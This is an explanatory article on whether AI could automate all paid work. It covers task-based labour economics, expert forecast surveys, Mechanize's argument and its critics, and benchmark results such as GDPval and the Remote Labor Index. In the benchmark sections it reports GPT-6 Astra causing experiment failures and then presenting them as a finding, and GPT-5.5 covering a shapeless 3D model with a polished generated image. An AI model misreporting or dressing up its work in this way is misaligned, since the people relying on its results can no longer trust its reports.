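# Full automation of jobs by AI: the arguments for and against, and how its economic value is estimated

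## What full automation means, and the economics needed to discuss it

Full automation is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines can do every task that employers now pay people to do, cheaply enough that firms would use them. The machines would be AI systems, with robots for physical work. Economists have worried about machines replacing labour since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote a chapter on the subject, but they usually considered a single trade or industry, whose displaced workers could find jobs elsewhere. The heads of the leading AI companies now expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any work a person can do, given enough computing power and, for physical work, machines to control. Advances in AI have led economists to begin modelling how full automation would affect output and wages.

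People disagree about whether and when full automation will come, and what it would be worth. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people interpret claims like "AI will do most jobs by 2040" differently. That claim can be a forecast of what a laboratory could demonstrate, what firms would buy, or how many people will still have work.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work that produces one needed result, such as a reconciled bank statement, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Economists have largely studied technology through tasks since a 2003 paper by David Autor and co-authors. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that they do so because a new tool rarely takes over a whole job at once. Autor's group found that the American shift away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly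 within occupations, so counting only job titles would have missed most of it.

O\*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks, each with an importance score out of 100. Recording information in accounting software scores 94 and checking figures and postings 92. Lower scores go to receiving and banking cash and cheques (87), reconciling or reporting discrepancies (82), and a combined item for filing, answering the telephone and routine correspondence (81). Most of this is work on figures and documents, but somebody has to take the cheques to the bank, and resolving a discrepancy may mean walking over to a colleague to ask what an invoice was for. Two thirds of the clerks in O\*NET's survey have face-to-face discussions every day.

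35% of these clerks described their job as "not at all automated", even though they spend their days in accounting software. Presumably they see the software as a tool they operate rather than as automation, and that distinction is sound. A machine automates a task when it delivers the needed result without a person doing the work, and assists when it helps a person do the work faster or better. For example, accounting software assists a clerk if it suggests an account code and waits for approval, but automates the task if it posts the entry on its own.

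Assistance can still eliminate jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff. If a whole job sped up that much, one clerk could do the work of four. Whether the other three kept their jobs would depend on how much more bookkeeping customers wanted, but assistance would never reduce the number of clerks needed to zero.

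A claim like "AI can do 80% of this job" also needs a unit, such as the share of tasks or the share of working time. By one widely used method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that language models could help with them. These include treatment plans, records and referrals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up 16% of the therapist's working time. They multiply how often workers do each task by how long it takes each time. To estimate the durations, they have a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then fit the results into a normal working day. The durations are therefore rough, though the researchers checked them against data from workers in several occupations. Weighting tasks by time changes 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the exposure list.

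Economists also have to choose how finely to divide work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break it into pieces far smaller than O\*NET's. For example, "teach theories of economics" becomes recalling the theories, preparing slides, reading the students' faces and many other pieces. They use this division to answer a common response to worries about automation, that technology always creates new jobs. They argue that, at the finest level, a new job such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines things people could already do, so a machine that had mastered all the pieces could do the new job too. Their answer depends on this claim, which is an assumption of their model.

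### Ability, cost and employment

"Bookkeeping has been automated" could mean that machines can do all 28 tasks, that firms would save money by using them, or that nobody works as a bookkeeper any more. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and a system that does everything the clerk does, including the trip to the bank, costs $90,000, the clerk keeps the job even though the system could do it. If the system's price falls to $20,000, firms would gain by switching, but the clerk might still have the job because the law requires a human signature, clients like dealing with a person, or the clerk accepts lower pay. The clerk might also find a different job.

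People may still be able to find different jobs once machines can do everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) applies an old argument from trade: unless robots are better than people at everything in the same proportion, people keep a comparative advantage somewhere, so there is a gain from employing them. This argument does not establish what wage they would earn. Korinek and Suh note that a society may also decide to keep priests, judges and lawmakers human even when machines could do the work. In their model, enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing.

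Full automation, as defined at the start, requires both the claim about ability and the claim about cost to be true, but doesn't specify what happens to employment. If only the claim about ability is true, automation is merely technically possible.

In practice, economists treat employment as a separate matter from what AI can do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave respondents a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Under this scenario, economists forecast that 55% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050, against 62% now, and that the economy would grow 3.5% a year. The labour force includes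 people looking for work. The experts as a whole attributed about half of the decline, some 10 million jobs, to AI. These effects are small for such capable AI, though the scenario stops short of full automation because AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation and slow integration could delay adoption.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff, but 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was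 about equally strong. The two results are compatible because the first is about disagreement among experts, while the second is about disagreement between an AI company's staff and US workers.

### Expert forecasts and the wording of the question

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the surveys of AI researchers that produced the most quoted dates for full automation. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups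 were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

These are the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The years for a 10% chance, in the 2023 round, were 2027 and 2037.

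The right-hand column should show the same years as the left or earlier ones, because machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation made up of those tasks. Instead, its dates have been more than sixty years later every time. The original survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), already had the gap, with full automation of labour 122 years away. Different kinds of respondent cannot explain it, because the organisers assign questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey method. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they point out that the occupations group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of one job that is hard to automate may well lead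 people to give a later date. Researchers may also think an occupation contains something that a list of tasks leaves out.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Respondents who gave a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point for "every task" 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used another wording and asked about the share of "all tasks that humans are currently paid to do". The median forecast from people at three AI conferences in 2018 was 25 years until a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks, and 50 years for 99%.

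None of these dates concerns employment, though readers often assume they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2116 date as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's instructions excluded deployment.

A newer panel uses another definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a lower bar than "every task, better and more cheaply". It leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it would count a system that cost five times as much as a worker,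 though few firms would buy one to do that worker's job. In April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the likely year, if it happens, at 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. Despite the lower bar, the experts' date is three years later than the one from 2023.

AI Impacts itself recommends treating these dates as rough estimates. Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but the AI company OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Progress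 in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in jobs such as plumbing, but an error of 28 years is still a reason not to rely on the 2047 date, and even less on 2116. Forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there has been none.

### An economy that produces 100 a year

A small imaginary economy can illustrate the economic ideas needed to value automation. It produces goods and services worth 100 a year, which is its gross domestic product (GDP). Its 100 workers earn 0.6 each, so its wage bill is 60. (The world's wage bill is tens of trillions of dollars a year.) The remaining 40 of GDP goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and compute, the computing power that runs AI.

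A production function is a rule that gives the output from any amount of capital K and labour L:

Y = F(K, L)

A common production function, which fits this economy, is Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6. A is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Output doubles if capital and labour both double, but it rises by only about half if just the number of workers doubles, because twice as many people share the same machines.

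The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker when capital stays the same:

MPL = change in Y ÷ change in L

Adding a 101st worker raises the economy's output from 100 to about 100.6, so the marginal product is 0.6, and competition pushes the wage to the same level. If the wage were 0.5, any firm could gain 0.1 by hiring one more person, so firms would bid the wage up to 0.6. If it were 0.7, they would lay workers off. The equality is approximate, because real employers often have some power to pay less than the marginal product, while minimum wages and unions push wages up.

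Wages reflect the value of one more or one fewer worker, so adding them up doesn't give the value of replacing every worker. Under this production function, losing one worker reduces output by about 0.6, but losing all 100 would reduce it by far more than 60, because output with no labour is zero.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily capital can stand in for labour. With w for the wage and r for the yearly cost of a unit of capital,

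σ = % change in K/L ÷ % change in w/r

If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, machines and workers are complements, and if one becomes plentiful, the other's share of income rises. Suppose capital per worker doubles in the small economy. Labour's share of income rises from 60% to 75% if σ is 0.5, stays at 60% if σ is 1, and falls to about 51% if σ is 2.

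The value of σ depends, though, on what is substituting for what. Korinek and Suh assume a σ below 1 between tasks, because more invoicing does not make up for missing deliveries. But they treat machines and workers as perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do. In their model, automation moves tasks one by one from the group that only people can do to the group that either people or machines can do.

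Labour's part of income has a name, the labour share:

labour share = wL ÷ Y = 60 ÷ 100

The labour share can fall while wages rise. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 and the wage bill from 60 to 120, the labour share drops from 60% to 12%, but every worker earns twice as much as before. Forethought illustrates this with Italians, who earn far less in total than the rest of the world but more than they would if they were the only people in it. The standard models of automation imply a labour share close to zero once automation goes far enough, but that alone doesn't determine whether pay rises or falls.

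GDP, wages and profits are flows, so much per year. Market capitalisation, the total price of a company's shares or of all companies' shares, is a stock: a price at one moment for a claim on all the profits to come. To set a yearly wage bill against the value of the stock market is like comparing a year's rent with the price of the house. Present value, what a stream of future income is worth today, links the two. For an income that stays the same for ever it is

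V = yearly income ÷ discount rate

At a discount rate of 5%, capital's 40 a year is worth 800. The stock market in this economy would be worth less, since part of the 40 goes to replacing worn-out machines, and households, governments and unlisted firms own much of the capital. Now suppose automation permanently moves 10 a year from wages to the owners of capital. Capital is then worth 1,000, a gain of 200 for its owners, even though output is still 100.

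## The argument that AI could do all paid work

The fullest case for full automation comes from people who went into business to bring it about. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded the San Francisco company Mechanize in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces, so far mainly for software engineering, in which AI companies train and test their models. That October Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argued that machines will end up doing virtually every job, whatever anyone decides now. With one step added from an earlier article by Barnett (the second), the argument goes like this:

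1. Machines can in principle do any task that people do.
2. AI is general, so it can also learn the new tasks that a changing economy creates.
3. Once one machine can do a task, a firm can add more machines without hiring or training anyone.
4. Firms and countries that take people out of the work outcompete those that keep them in.
5. So machines will eventually do virtually all paid work.

The founders gain commercially if engineers and investors believe this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million early in 2026. Google then discussed a $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and staff, and Besiroglu and reportedly more than ten of the company's engineers moved to Google DeepMind, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

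### Whether any task is closed to machines

Barnett and colleagues state the first premise, that "any task can, in principle, be performed by a machine", without arguing for it. The usual defence is that people work with brains and bodies, which are physical systems, and nobody has found anything in them that a machine could not in principle reproduce. The main exception is work that buyers value because a person does it, such as live music, since even a perfect imitation would lack part of what they are paying for.

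Some problems are impossible for any intelligence to solve. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to a machine-learning conference in July, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives the example of a precise weather forecast a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out. Such limits affect how far machines could surpass people, but the premise is only that machines could match people.

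The premise is plausible, but it doesn't show that such machines would be cheaper than human workers or that they will be built soon. A machine that could mend a tap, but only at a cost of $10,000, would satisfy it, and so would one that nobody will know how to build for three hundred years.

### New tasks and the history of new jobs

People usually reply to predictions of mass automation that new jobs will appear, and history supports this. Narayanan gives several examples. When cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers grew. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be basically extinct in five years, but they have adopted AI enthusiastically and there are now more of them. AI came close to human quality in translation nearly ten years ago, yet the number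 of translators has stayed roughly level. Each new wave of programming tools has made programmers nearly ten times as productive, while their employment has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000.

Suppose 100 bank branches employ 10 tellers each. Machines then take over half of each teller's work, so each branch needs only 5. Because branches are now cheaper to run, banks open another 200, and the number of tellers rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If the machines had taken over all of the tellers' work, there would be no tellers, however many branches opened.

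Proponents think this pattern will end because growing demand for a service creates jobs only if some of the work still needs people, and a new occupation employs people only if they do it better or more cheaply than machines. Barnett argues that earlier technologies automated specific tasks, whereas AGI could take over the whole range of work, including any tasks created in future (quoted in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay). On a 2026 panel, Besiroglu applied this argument to his own trade, software engineering. He said there was never a promise that compilers and high-level programming languages would do everything a software engineer does, but he expects AI to do so in a couple of decades (transcript, *Stanford Leadership Forum 2026*).

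This is a good answer to the simple claim that new jobs always appear. In the historical cases, machines always left some of the work to people, so those cases are a poor guide to what would happen if machines could do all of it. They do show how easily outsiders underestimate the work that remains. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work before AI sped it up, and he argues that the other two parts are growing. Erdil, who has a similar view of jobs in general, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that people imagine travel agents just book hotels and flights, when that isn't most of the job.

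The second premise also requires AI to learn new tasks about as readily as people do, which is less certain. Mechanize relies on reinforcement learning: a model attempts a task in a simulation, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The journalist Kevin Roose doubted that this would work for nontechnical jobs where success is hard to measure, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* endorses his doubt. Narayanan also thinks AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can check, and he regards creativity as the clearest example of a task without such a check. He hypothesizes that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it and that current systems can't. OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, two months after his talk, weakens the claim that AI is far from great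 feats of creativity, but it fits his distinction because mathematicians can check a proof.

If AI needs a separate simulation and grader to learn each new kind of work, people will do that work while these are being built, and an economy that keeps producing new tasks will keep employing people. If AI can learn a new task from a manual and a week's practice, as a new employee might, new tasks will no longer provide those jobs.

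### A thousand robots for a thousand rooms

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning a room to explain why firms will prefer machines that replace workers. One is to give a human cleaner tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish. The other is to build a humanoid robot that cleans the room alone. The first method always requires a person in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners.

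Suppose better tools let a cleaner do 20 rooms a day instead of 10. A thousand rooms then take 50 cleaners instead of 100, and two thousand rooms take 100. However good the tools are, cleaning more rooms takes more cleaners, who must be hired and trained. If robots do the cleaning, the number of rooms that can be cleaned depends only on the number of robots.

The comparison assumes that the robots are cheap and that nobody has to check their work. The second assumption is hard to meet. Narayanan points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, which a firm can then safely hand over, or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so that somebody has to check everything. If checking a room takes five minutes, a thousand rooms take about 83 hours, or a day's work for ten people. Ten checkers are far fewer than 50 cleaners, but this isn't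 full automation, and the number of checkers still grows with the number of rooms.

The argument that AI workers can be copied cheaply is also harder to apply to cleaning, because every robot needs motors, materials and repairs. It applies better to office work, where a company has to train each new bookkeeper but an AI developer can train a model once and run as many copies as its compute allows.

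### Whether societies can choose a different technology

Barnett and colleagues think societies can't decide against replacing people with AI if doing so is profitable, because technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone prefers. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Whole societies have also developed similar technologies and institutions independently. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found that the Aztecs, too, had developed irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

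This is good evidence that one engineer's refusal to build something rarely prevents it. It is weaker evidence that the inventions were inevitable, since an invention that nobody made leaves no record. Drago gives some examples of inventions that people did not develop further at the time. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. Greeks built a primitive analog computer in the second century BC, and nothing so complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

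Barnett and colleagues don't need such a strong claim. Later in the essay, they defend the narrower claim that societies cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also heat homes, but many built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage.

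Drago objects that this claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, one can say that its advantage must have been too small. The objection is fair unless somebody measures the advantage first. Researchers can measure automation's advantage by comparing the costs of firms that keep people in the process with those of firms that don't.

Drago proposes developing AI that helps people as a better substitute for AI that replaces them. He thinks it could follow the path of solar power, which was once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels but became competitive as governments subsidised it and manufacturers learned by producing more. AI that helps people would have many more potential customers than AI that replaces them, so its makers would get feedback and improve it faster. He suggests powerful tools for narrow fields, and personal AI systems that learn from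 one individual's data and work only for that person. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing the second kind, so he too has a commercial interest.

The comparison with solar power is imperfect. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so solar only had to get cheaper to compete. A firm that employs a worker with an AI tool pays for both, and only the tool gets cheaper as producers gain experience. The pair can compete with a machine working alone only as long as the person adds more value than their wage. Drago hopes that local knowledge, taste and judgement will be worth that much, but says he cannot guarantee it.

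He also points out that Mechanize is itself steering technology by speeding up automation before good alternatives exist. Its founders could accept this, since their essay says the only real choice is whether to hasten the change. But if people can choose the order in which technologies are invented, they may also be able to choose the outcome. Drago argues that people will pay for tools that keep them employable while they still have incomes, but that the market for these tools could collapse once enough of them have lost their jobs.

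### Law, licensing and liability

Law can keep people in work that machines could do. Narayanan says regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's AI systems, in many cases for good reasons, and will need to change before firms can fully adopt them. On the Stanford panel, the economist Susan Athey gave the example of new drugs. AI can suggest many more of them, but each still needs human trials, and speeding up approval may take an act of Congress. She said such obstacles can stop progress even when the economic returns are very high.

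Where licensing law allows only a registered accountant to sign an audit, the accountant keeps that task however cheap the machine is. Liability affects automation by changing its cost. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a system that cost $20,000 a year replaced a clerk who cost $50,000. If the system's mistakes cost the firm $35,000 a year more in damages or insurance than the clerk's did, the clerk would be cheaper. Narayanan says that companies that rushed to automate are now finding costs of this kind, for example when an agent deletes live data.

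Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology's use, but argue that a country which chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. The pressure to adopt it depends on the industry. A country that made its carmakers employ people they didn't need would lose sales to foreign rivals. A country that insisted on human judges would also have higher costs, but its citizens couldn't take their disputes to a cheaper court abroad. Legal protection could therefore last much longer for judges than for car workers.

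### "Eventually" and "soon"

The premises don't include a date, and in April 2025 the founders expected full automation to take decades. Erdil told Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does in around 2045. Besiroglu's estimate was five years, or 20%, sooner. The trade news site Outsource Accelerator reported that year that Barnett expected full automation to take 10 to 20 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu expected it to take 20 to 30.

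Besiroglu explained their reasoning to Patel. In about ten years, developers had increased the compute used to train the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A major new ability, such as playing complex games or using language fluently, had appeared about once every three orders of magnitude. To do all remote work, AI might need several more abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects and acting independently. But he thought compute might grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, chip factories and power plants took up a sizeable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for about one more ability. The argument is weakest in its count of abilities, because there is no agreed way to say where one ends and the next begins, or how many a job requires.

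Besiroglu still spoke of decades in 2026, when he told the Stanford panel that he expected AI to gradually automate knowledge workers' tasks over the next one to five years, and to automate probably the majority of work in the US economy within one to three decades. Barnett and Erdil signed the October 2025 essay, which predicts that machines will win "in the long-run" and gives no date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked other prominent forecasters and found that everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

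Some heads of AI companies expect much faster change. The New York Times' *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI as predicting that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. It also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. The premises above don't imply either prediction.

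One argument that full automation will come soon relies on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Information reported that many researchers believe the first company to achieve it will pull away from its rivals, and that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to match a full human researcher by March 2028. Narayanan answers that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence are separate, and that none implies any other. A laboratory might have AI design its own successors and find them mainly faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to check. Before AI could transform the economy, systems would still have to become reliable, firms connect them to their existing software, professions make their unwritten knowledge available, and laws change. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone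 out of work.

This argument is convincing that the change will not be sudden, but less so about how long it will take, because better AI could speed up connecting software and recording unwritten knowledge. Clinical trials and legislation are harder to speed up. Narayanan says his framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

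Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades, so his dates are close to Besiroglu's. But he thinks people will then be directing machines, much as a crane operator does, while Besiroglu expects machines to do most of the work. Who is right depends partly on whether AI that excels at well-defined problems can also handle the messiness of real workplaces. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

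## How much paid work AI can do now

Researchers can partly test whether AI can cope with real workplaces, and since 2025 several groups have built tests from work that people are paid to do. Their results differ widely, mainly because the groups chose different work and set different standards for success.

### Tests built from office and freelance work

The test that covers the most occupations is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. There are 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better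 one or declare a tie. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%. Experts preferred its work on 60% of tasks and declared a tie on another 14%. Much stronger models have come out since, so AI can probably do better on these tasks now.

A score of 74% doesn't mean AI could do 74% of the work in those occupations. OpenAI chose occupations with a lot of digital work, and each task comes with full instructions and only the files it requires. The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. A firm could still send a price quote that lost because its layout was plainer, but if quotes lose because the price is wrong, the firm needs someone to check every quote.

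*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do through the platform Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, though a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

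The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best rates up to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest:

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the early rise came from improvements to the test set-up. In the first round, models had one hour and $30 per project, on a computer that lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The models also improved. In much the same set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% in July, less than half Fable 5's rate.

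Full automation depends on cost as well as ability, and these figures allow a rough check on cost. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and about 16 in 100 projects produced acceptable results. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost roughly $950, more than the $633 that clients paid the average freelancer. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per acceptable result. The true costs are lower because most projects finish below the cap, but neither figure includes paying someone to check which results are acceptable.

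That checking is skilled work. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a shapeless 3D model along with a good-looking picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, and AI was still bad at that kind of work. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so AI grading can help track progress, but a client who relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

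In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards employees apply to one another. A score of 100% would mean that employees were happy to hand the task over to the model. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

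*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six tested met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI ability. This is a small test of one unusual workplace, and people judging their own possible replacements may be strict. However, they know better than an outside grader what they would accept from a colleague. They also let AI pass at one task, making basic charts, which they removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task.

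### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task AI can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, mentions a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may take a different amount of time, and it can fail at shorter tasks.

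The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would take about five years to get from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. But progress has sped up. Opus 4.5 came out eight months after the paper, with a horizon nearly five times the longest one of March 2025, which amounts to a doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, getting from Opus 4.5's horizon to 2,000 hours would take about two and a half years. A 2026 report by METR describes the abilities that matter for AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

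Even then, models would fail at half of the year-long tasks, and the result would apply mainly to software. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on its freelance projects, but it didn't work because AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. AI could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, yet it finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's figures are therefore strong evidence that AI could soon do most of a programmer's well-defined tasks, but they are little help in predicting when it could do an architect's.

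### How one model can score both 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks in GDPval and 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, where it ran at a lower effort setting. The developers of both tests describe them as measuring real, economically valuable work.

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The AI gets the client's request and a price list, looks up World Health Organization standards on the web, and fills in a spreadsheet. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wants a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations that show their features. The AI gets photographs of the earbuds from several angles. The freelancer who did this job reported spending 60 hours on it.

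The type of material is a more likely explanation for the gap than lenient grading or project length. A quote consists of words and numbers, which language models handle well, whereas the earbuds require a model to interpret photographs, operate 3D software, and detect when a curve looks wrong. Brand and Burnham point out that AI models are generally weaker at such work. They add that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers used in the test, so the models had to use less capable programs. Lenient grading can't explain much of the gap, since people compare the AI's work with a professional's in both tests. Length probably can't either, since longer freelance projects are no harder for AI.

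Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so their test contains a lot of design, video and audio work. They also left out anything that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service. Fable 5.2's 41% rate therefore applies to a particular kind of freelance work, not to remote work as a whole.

Partial credit can also make a model's score higher than the share of projects it completes. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. It scores 90% on average if graders count requirements, as Epoch's staff do, but it meets all ten only 35% of the time. This is how models could meet 65% of Epoch's requirements without doing a single task well enough for Epoch to hand it over.

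Some testers also choose hard tasks on purpose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report results on 206 tasks in fields where they think the best models will be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 scores 16.4%, well under half its rate on the freelance projects. Safety filters that stop models from doing some work in biology and cybersecurity account for part of the shortfall, which reflects what the companies allow rather than what the models can do. Testers also have a reason to keep scores low, because a test on which every good model scores 95% is useless for ranking them.

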